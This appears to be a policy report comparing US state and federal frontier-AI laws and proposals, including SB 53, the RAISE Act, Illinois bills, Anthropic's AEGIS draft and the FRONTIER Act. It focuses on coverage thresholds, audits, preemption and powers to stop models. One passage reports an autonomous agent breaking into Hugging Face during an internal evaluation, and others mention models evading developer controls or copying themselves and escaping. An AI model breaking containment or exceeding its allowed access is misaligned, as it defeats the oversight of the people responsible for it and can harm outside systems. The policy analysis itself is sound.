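These audits test compliance more than safety. An auditor can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and followed its own release rules, but a developer that set a lenient capability threshold might still pass. The audits do make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it, which outsiders would struggle to detect from the company's own reports alone.

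Illinois also took parts of its law from New York. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a disclosure statement that developers file with the state, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three match New York's amended RAISE Act.

### A liability shield with a different threshold

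OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026, and by April it was before a Senate committee. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes its main provision as a shield against liability for "critical harms". The shield would protect developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

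Quartz (2026) reports that SB 3444 would cover any model built with more than $100 million in computing, and that critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or someone's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's legislature had passed the same casualty and damage figures in June 2025 to define the harms a developer had to prevent, whereas SB 3444 used them to define harms for which victims could not sue the developer.

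This reverses what a developer wants from a coverage threshold. A company below the threshold in SB 53 or the RAISE Act avoids duties, but under SB 3444 it would have missed out on protection. A start-up with a $20 million model would have remained open to lawsuits from which OpenAI was shielded, so a high threshold, which usually spares small companies, would have favoured the largest ones.

The harm threshold would also, oddly, let developers claim immunity only for more harmful accidents. If an accident involved no such weapon, did little damage to property and seriously injured 90 people, they could sue under ordinary law. If it injured 110, the developer could claim the shield.

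Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is an overstatement, since the bill did not shield reckless or intentional conduct. But the company's position is consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which it proposed replacing much of the state's power to act before a catastrophe with liability afterward. A law that removed both that power and liability would leave little to deter a careless developer.

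A defender of SB 3444 could answer that no company can insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster caused by a stranger, and that the liability shield rewards openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed a similar exchange to Congress in June 2025, offering liability protection to developers that published certain documents about their models. But by 2026 SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Unless SB 3444 required much fuller reports, Illinois would have been giving them liability protection for something they had to do anyway.

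### The coverage rules compared

| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with the main duties | Other developers of covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | No duties |
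| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed 2026) | More than $100 million in computing | None: the bill offers a liability shield | Not applicable |

Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not fit this table. Newsom signed both in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney also describes SB 813 as a framework for third-party assessment.

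As described, both laws cover who may check an AI system and how. Such a law needs a rule for deciding who is a competent auditor, but it can work without a compute or revenue threshold for developers. A registry could still help companies above Illinois's $500 million threshold, which by 2028 will need auditors with the right expertise and no conflicts of interest.

### Why developers wanted the same rule everywhere

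The industry argued publicly that inconsistent state laws would make compliance harder. Hedger warned of a "compliance nightmare" if state laws contradicted one another, and Samuels said alignment would give clearer expectations to companies operating across state lines. Shared definitions do save companies work. For example, if New York had counted distilled models and California had not, a laboratory would have had to decide state by state which of its models needed a published report.

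A shared revenue threshold helps the largest companies much less than it helps well-funded laboratories with low sales. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that each state's law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. Google would have been a large developer under either version of the RAISE Act. The low-sales laboratories gained because New York's cost test could otherwise have subjected them to the full duties, whatever California did.

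Google and OpenAI gained more from the rest of California's text, which set lower fines and did not ban the release of dangerous models. The lobbyists asked New York to match California's milder law, so making the two laws uniform would also mean lighter rules in New York. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become a ceiling.

Developers were also thinking about federal legislation. When Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some people had already suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, and each state that copies it strengthens that case. Governor Hochul made a similar point when she described the two states' laws as a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind.

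### Lobbying or copying?

Axios's account of the New York negotiations is good evidence of lobbying for the text of California's SB 53. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also attributes the final version to a combination of industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. But no developer or trade group appears to have argued publicly for a $500 million threshold in particular. They did not need to, because the figure came with the rest of SB 53's wording once Hochul agreed to start from that bill.

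Illinois legislators seem to have copied the coverage rule in SB 315 from earlier state laws and put their effort into the duties the bill imposes. Crowell & Moring call California's law a model for the bill, and the provisions it shares with New York's law suggest that the drafters used both. If the industry had dictated the bill, the audits would probably have been dropped, as they were in California and New York.

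Legislators also copied rules that most of the industry disliked. New York's original thresholds came from SB 1047, which OpenAI, Meta and the main trade associations had opposed and Newsom had vetoed. Drafters borrow existing definitions because doing so saves time and the definitions have already been through one round of debate.

More states may copy the $500 million threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, based on laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 ties that requirement to a rule about which developers are covered, so a state that borrows the requirement may borrow the rule too. Three states now use the $500 million figure, but this is weak evidence that it is a good one, because the other two appear to have copied it from California.

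## What coverage does Anthropic now propose to Congress, and why is it disputed?

While New York and Illinois were adopting California's thresholds, Anthropic proposed different ones to Congress. It published them in June 2026 in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. By October it was also circulating a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among a few congressional offices. The framework would cover more models than California's SB 53, but not always more companies. The draft bill caused a much angrier argument, mostly about who could stop a dangerous model and how great the danger would have to be.

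### The June framework

Anthropic proposes that Congress regulate developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| | Anthropic's 2025 examples | SB 53's main duties | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A possible test, with no figure | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
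| Annual revenue | About $100 million | More than $500 million from any business, including affiliates | More than $500 million from AI, adjusted for inflation |
| Annual spending | About $1 billion on R&D or capital | No test | More than $1 billion on AI R&D |
| Combination | Unclear | Compute and revenue | Compute, and either revenue or spending |
| Developers that meet only the compute test | Unclear | Lighter duties | No duties |
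| Review | Periodic | Yearly, by a state department that advises the legislature | At least yearly, by a government agency |

Anthropic's proposed compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the European Union's. Anthropic says it based the proposal's scope on its current understanding of how much training a dangerous model needs, but it gives no calculation. The technology investor David Sacks objected to the lower threshold, although the proposal's size tests would exclude small companies.

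Lowering the compute threshold mainly affects large companies. For example, the framework would cover a laboratory that earns $2 billion a year from AI but has never trained a model with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which SB 53 does not. The lower threshold would also cover smaller models from companies already subject to SB 53, because the California law's main duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

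The revenue test is narrower than both earlier versions. Its threshold is five times the one in Anthropic's 2025 example, and it counts only revenue from AI. If a retailer with $40 billion in sales owns a laboratory that earns $30 million and spends $200 million on research, SB 53 counts the retailer's sales and gives the laboratory the full set of duties. Under the framework, the laboratory would have none of those duties. The restriction to AI revenue is sensible but will be hard to apply to companies that sell AI as part of something else, because Anthropic does not define the term. An accountant would have to decide, for example, how much of an office-software subscription's revenue comes from the bundled assistant.

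The spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. California imposes only its lighter duties on such a laboratory. The spending test is still narrower than Anthropic's 2025 example, which also counted capital spending. A company that spends $700 million on AI research and $2 billion on data centres would have met the old test but might not meet the new one.

Anthropic also left out California's lower tier. For example, a start-up might have $40 million in revenue, spend $300 million a year on research and train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have the lighter duties in California but no duties under the framework.

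Developers covered by the framework would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of those three worse. Anthropic's list omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in SB 53's list and adds automated research. Anthropic expects that governments may need to change its list.

Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may one day take less computing power to train, in which case a capability threshold might make sense. It does not suggest such a threshold or offer its own AI Safety Levels as one. An agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society, but the framework leaves open whether the agency could change the figures itself.

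Anthropic offered Congress several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish its required reports, hired an unqualified evaluator or one with a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid new releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Congress could require the agency to go through a court first.

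### From the framework to the AEGIS draft

The draft bill is dated 29 September 2026. Politico covered it on 16 October, and AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text.

It is unclear whether the draft repeats the June thresholds. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the $500 million and $1 billion figures but attributes them to the framework. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke to AFP of "frontier developers" and "the most powerful models" without giving a number. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework into legislative language, which makes a similar coverage rule likely. But the draft departs from the framework on enforcement, so its coverage rule may differ too.

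According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

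The process would normally start with an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce. To suspend the model, Commerce would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

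Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

This test is stricter than the one Anthropic outlined in June, because a risk can be significant without being imminent. The June framework would also have let an agency seek to stop further releases because a company had skipped its evaluation or obstructed the evaluator, whereas the draft reportedly allows blocking only for imminent catastrophic risk. Under the draft, a developer that withheld information from its evaluator might face a penalty, but Commerce could struggle to gather the evidence it needed to block the model.

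Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Cimino, states would keep their child protection and whistleblower laws and their common law of liability.

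The draft's effect on smaller developers depends on whom it covers. If it binds only large developers but preempts state frontier laws for everyone, the start-up with $40 million in revenue would lose its duties under California law without gaining any federal ones. In June, Anthropic had proposed limiting preemption to specific federal functions, such as testing covered models, which might have kept state rules in place for such a start-up.

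### The FRONTIER Act and its June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already written a rival proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. Its main duties applied to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among these developers.

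The draft borrowed heavily from the states, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers" as one of the draft's departures from them. The House draft set this threshold at $50 million, including affiliates, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A well-funded lab with no revenue could therefore have trained any model without having duties under either tier.

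Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes that the auditors would have evaluated whether companies were doing enough to reduce risk. That is more demanding than Illinois's compliance audits. In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

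On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, sets out its three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue.
- A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. The figures are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months.
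- A "very large" developer, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed organisation that assesses it continuously. About five companies qualify.

The commentary joins the revenue and spending figures with "plus", which suggests that a developer must meet both. But it also says the spending test catches laboratories with modest revenue and enormous costs, which makes most sense if either test is enough. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing would be a large developer if either test is enough, but would have only the basic duties if the bill requires both.

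If FRONTIER's size thresholds are read as joined by "or", they are far lower than those in Anthropic's framework. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year for three years would pass FRONTIER's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months but fall well short of Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in a single year. Anthropic's compute threshold is lower than FRONTIER's, however, so neither rule is broader in every respect.

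FRONTIER would also let the Commerce Secretary directly suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill would exclude other procedures. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on catastrophic-risk grounds except through this one.

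### The Senate talks and other bills

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill could let the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model, or what role the courts would play. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean, and its report gives no coverage threshold.

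| Proposal | Main coverage | Power to set standards | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A federal centre licenses auditors | None | Displaces rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties by revenue and spending | Commerce has broad rulemaking powers | Commerce, by its own order | Displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
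| Senate draft | Unclear | Commerce can demand proof of reasonable precautions | Under negotiation, with a role for federal courts | Displaces laws on certain AI risks |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | "Frontier developers", with the figures unclear | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Displaces the same three kinds of rule as FRONTIER and bars state suspensions |

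Two other federal bills use familiar thresholds in unusual ways. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to a system if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This appears to exempt a new model for its first months on the market, however capable it is, because it had no revenue the year before.

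A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would base coverage on training compute alone, regardless of a developer's revenue. The developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in government testing before release. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

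### Would the draft make a dangerous model harder to stop?

Nathan Calvin, who defended the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and now works for the advocacy group Encode, thought Anthropic's draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's comments in the newsletter thezvi.

State courts have general powers to order a company to stop doing something dangerous. Calvin's first main objection was that the draft appeared to stop states from using those powers to suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk. His second was that the remaining federal power would be very hard to use, because Commerce would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent and show in detail that no alternative would prevent it. He also complained that the judge had to weigh the harm of blocking a model but was not instructed to weigh the harm of leaving it in use.

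His first objection is the stronger one. In October, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking courts to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to a second post on thezvi. It is uncertain whether those suits would have succeeded, but the draft could have ruled out the remedy they sought. His second objection is weaker because a judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, since it is the whole basis of Commerce's request. Still, the one-sided instruction would help a developer's lawyers argue that an order costs too much.

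Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but accepted that the government must be able to meet the standard when necessary. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an AI system might be irreversible. He added that under the workplace-safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. If so, Cimino's comparison supports a faster procedure than the one his critics found in the draft.

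Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse of emergency powers. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the President to use them responsibly.

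It is less clear that the draft would solve this problem. Cimino said it did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the government might still have been able to force the June suspension. To address the risk of abuse, FRONTIER lets Commerce act first but limits how long an order lasts and makes the government justify it at a prompt hearing. That seems better suited to an emergency, though a company could lose weeks of business before it won.

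### Is the harm threshold too high?

Anthropic's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53, as Cimino pointed out, and both the June House draft and FRONTIER use them. Encode, then called Encode Justice, was itself one of SB 53's sponsors, according to the California Assembly.

SB 53 uses these figures to determine which risks a company must plan for, but Anthropic's draft, like FRONTIER, also uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. SB 53's use of the figures is therefore a weak argument for using them in the draft.

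The death threshold hardly matters for the worst dangers. An engineered pandemic could kill far more than 50 people, so lowering the threshold to ten would not make it easier to block a model that could help cause one. Commerce would still need to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which may be impossible if the evidence is laboratory tests and nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. Calvin's objections to the standard of proof therefore matter more here than any objection to the figures.

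The figures matter more for incidents that cause little damage but reveal a serious loss of control. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Mowshowitz cited this break-in to argue that an incident without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would trigger nothing, even though any reasonable person would want the company to report it.

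He was probably wrong about reporting. Cimino said the draft required a report when a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face breach. FRONTIER would also require a report, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's June framework counted a loss of control only if it caused death or injury.

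Mowshowitz had a better case on blocking. A model that escapes and does modest damage may do much more next time, yet under either bill the government could stop it only by showing that a catastrophe was imminent. A lower threshold would let officials act after the first incident, but it would also let them suspend a widely used model over a fairly minor breach, the sort of power Anthropic fears. Cimino did not defend the figures very firmly, saying it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

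Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, also complained that the draft covered fewer types of risk than existing state laws. Published summaries of the draft's blocking power support his complaint, since they include biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

### Evaluators and rules that can change

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), FRONTIER would create an under secretary of commerce who could license evaluators. Bullock thought licensing was the bare minimum. He argued that without it, evaluators would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

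Anthropic had warned of the same danger in June. Its framework suggested that the government might rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random, and explore a licensing system. Cimino said in October that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". The bill leaves this gap even though it relies on evaluators to alert the government to imminent danger.

Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With state rules displaced as well, only a new act of Congress could tighten the law. Bullock described rulemaking as very strong in FRONTIER and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. The draft's rigidity is hard to reconcile with the June framework, in which Anthropic recommended reviewing the coverage criteria yearly and said regulators could help keep guidance up to date.

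FRONTIER would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Canary Institute planned to ask the bill's sponsors to allow officials to lower it too. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had also wanted officials to have the power only to raise the threshold.

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier laboratories had, but he thought FRONTIER was stronger where it mattered most and that a new bill should go further than one introduced in July. He preferred the draft on some points, because evaluators would work with a developer continuously and have better access to information, although he thought the access provision had constitutional problems. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. The draft also protects whistleblowers, which FRONTIER as introduced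 did not.

### State law and the timing of the draft

Anthropic's position on state law was awkward because it had said in June that Congress should not displace state laws unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. Bores said that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law, including on reporting deadlines and models that companies use internally. He concluded that, by Anthropic's own standard, the draft should not have displaced state law at all.

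Cimino said the company would revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. This would answer part of Calvin's objection, but requiring companies to be able to shut down a model is different from a court ordering them to do it. Cimino also said some members of Congress would not support a law that failed to limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

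Mowshowitz accepted that a bill sent to Congress need not contain everything its author wants, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was offering this compromise as late as September. The Hugging Face breach and warnings from AI company employees had strengthened support for regulation since June, and he expected the November elections to strengthen it further. He accused Anthropic of trying to secure preemption while Republicans still controlled Congress.

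On 16 September, before Anthropic wrote its draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode and many other groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Anthropic's draft included the audits but not the standards or the floor.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. The draft protects Anthropic from an unfriendly administration, but it would protect OpenAI and Google equally, and a safety advocate who distrusted the President might also have written it that way. The draft's weak rules for evaluators are harder to explain by distrust of the President, because licensing evaluators need not give him any power to shut down a company.

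### What happened by early December

Congress did not act on any of these proposals before the election. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill the following week. By 29 September, the date on Anthropic's draft, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators could introduce it before the election. President Trump had also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

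On 5 November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. Nobody appears to have introduced it in either house by early December, and it is unclear whether Anthropic completed the revisions that Cimino promised.

The election changed the prospects for preemption. Democrats won majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined changes to FRONTIER that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. The changes would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). She had not published the full text by late November, and the reports on her outline do not mention new coverage thresholds.

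Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, was drafting a testing and disclosure bill with a similar floor, and still wanted Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the new members arrived. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and perhaps a vote in December. By 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) was discussing new rules as a task for the next Congress, and predicted that they would be hard to pass even then.

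## What federal coverage rules have OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI asked for?

In June 2026, Anthropic gave Congress figures for its proposed coverage rule, while OpenAI published a federal proposal without any. Three years earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted the government to license the most powerful models, which would have let officials refuse permission to build or release one.

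### A licence above a capability threshold

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (official transcript, US Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as proposing "licensing or registration requirements", which could be weaker, because a company that registers may only have to tell the government what it is doing. But Altman agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency that could take away a licence and put a company out of business.

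He proposed to Senator John Kennedy that a new agency license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would check that the company and its model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked Altman to define what such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, was to set a compute threshold. He said the number would have to change over time and might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

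When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that could help create novel biological agents and a model that could persuade or manipulate people, or influence their behaviour or beliefs. He was answering off the cuff and had offered to send something more thoughtful later, so the wording shouldn't carry too much weight. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could already write a persuasive letter, yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he didn't want licences for what models could do in 2023. Lawmakers would therefore have had to decide how much persuasive ability should require a licence, and how to measure it.

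Altman wanted licences for development as well as release, but under a pure capability test, a company might not learn that it had needed a licence until it had built the model. Congress could have used compute to decide who needed a licence to train a model and capability tests to decide who needed one to release it, but Altman did not propose this.

He wanted to spare smaller companies, open-source models and small-scale researchers by putting them under "a different framework", possibly with some rules of its own. California later did something similar by giving lighter duties to frontier developers with less revenue.

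The other two witnesses proposed covering different things. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the most dangerous uses, and did not think a new agency was necessary. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review before widespread deployment and gave the example of a product introduced to 100 million people. A threshold based on the number of users would cover a small company with a hugely popular app but leave out a laboratory that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

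### Microsoft's offer to help set the threshold

Microsoft, which backed OpenAI, published its own proposal nine days later. Its president, Brad Smith, set out the proposal in *Governing AI* (2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* lists its five main points, which include licensing for powerful foundation models and "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

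Licensing would depend on how powerful a model was, while the safety brakes would depend on what a system did. So an AI system running part of an electricity grid might need brakes even if its model was far too small to need a licence.

Microsoft later adapted the blueprint for India. Under that version, a company would need a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model, and the licence would depend on security protections and compliance with export controls. Microsoft asked for a threshold for regulation but did not propose a specific one. The Northlines reports that the company offered its "specialised knowledge" to help the government define it.

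Microsoft's offer was reasonable in 2023, because the companies building these models had most of the evidence about them. But a company that advises on a threshold can also work out which of its own and its competitors' products each possible number would cover, so a government that accepted the offer would have needed advice from someone else too.

In September 2023 Microsoft endorsed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. According to Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), the framework proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, with a risk-based approach to both models and uses. This could cover much more than a rule limited to frontier models, since a fairly weak model can have a high-risk use. The two senators' 2025 bill was narrower and used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

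### OpenAI's year of voluntary rules

By 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less. In March it asked the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, along with relief from state laws. The partnership would have covered the companies that chose to join, so the proposal didn't need a threshold.

In May Altman returned to the Senate and said the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, OpenAI took the same approach, asking California to accept a federal safety agreement in place of the state's own requirements.

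A decent argument for this position is that a company working closely with government evaluators may reveal more than it would to a regulator looking for violations. A voluntary scheme can also start before Congress agrees on legislation. But a careless developer can decline to join, and the public would then learn less about that developer than about the ones that joined, even though it most needs watching.

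### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI again called for compulsory rules on 2 June 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It proposed a federal law based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also asked Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

OpenAI described the covered companies differently for different duties:

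| Duty | Who would have it, in OpenAI's words |
|---|---|
| Test for severe risks, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and secure unreleased model weights | "Companies" |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance | "Large frontier developers" |
| Undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations | "Frontier developers above specified capability thresholds" |
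| Submit a model to CAISI before public release | Developers of "the most capable frontier models" |

None of these descriptions includes a number or a test. The three state laws also use the term "large frontier developer," and OpenAI may have meant Congress to copy their definition, since it called those laws' requirements a foundation. But it did not say so, and Congress could keep the requirements while changing the threshold.

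The capability thresholds are harder to specify. The technical assessments would focus first on recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems), highly capable models in internal use, and security. OpenAI wrote that policymakers lacked reliable ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement and asked CAISI to develop them urgently. Until CAISI does, Congress can't easily use that progress to decide which developers the assessments cover.

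The pre-release evaluation is the part of the blueprint closest to Altman's licence, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's best argument for this design is that CAISI isn't ready for more, because it needs permanent legal authority, money, technical staff and access to classified computers. An understaffed agency with a veto could hold up harmless models for months, and OpenAI wanted Congress to expand the agency's responsibilities gradually. OpenAI also believed in releasing improvements step by step, a view Altman had explained in 2023.

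But the deadline fails when CAISI has more models than it can evaluate in time, which is the situation that worries OpenAI. If the law allows 30 days and CAISI receives six models at once but can evaluate only four in that time, two could be released without a completed evaluation, and those two may not be the safest. Congress could instead let CAISI extend the deadline for a model whose early results look dangerous.

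OpenAI also wanted clear thresholds for when an updated model needs a new evaluation, so that developers could improve their products without repeating the evaluation each time. That makes sense for minor fixes, but a threshold based on extra compute could miss training that uses little compute and still makes a model much better at hacking. The rule would probably also need some quick capability tests.

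In the blueprint, OpenAI wanted federal agencies to ban from government-owned devices any frontier system that lacked a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign laboratory could still offer its model to the public, but officials couldn't use it on their work computers until it had been evaluated. The prospect of government sales would give some developers a reason to seek testing even if the compulsory rules didn't cover them.

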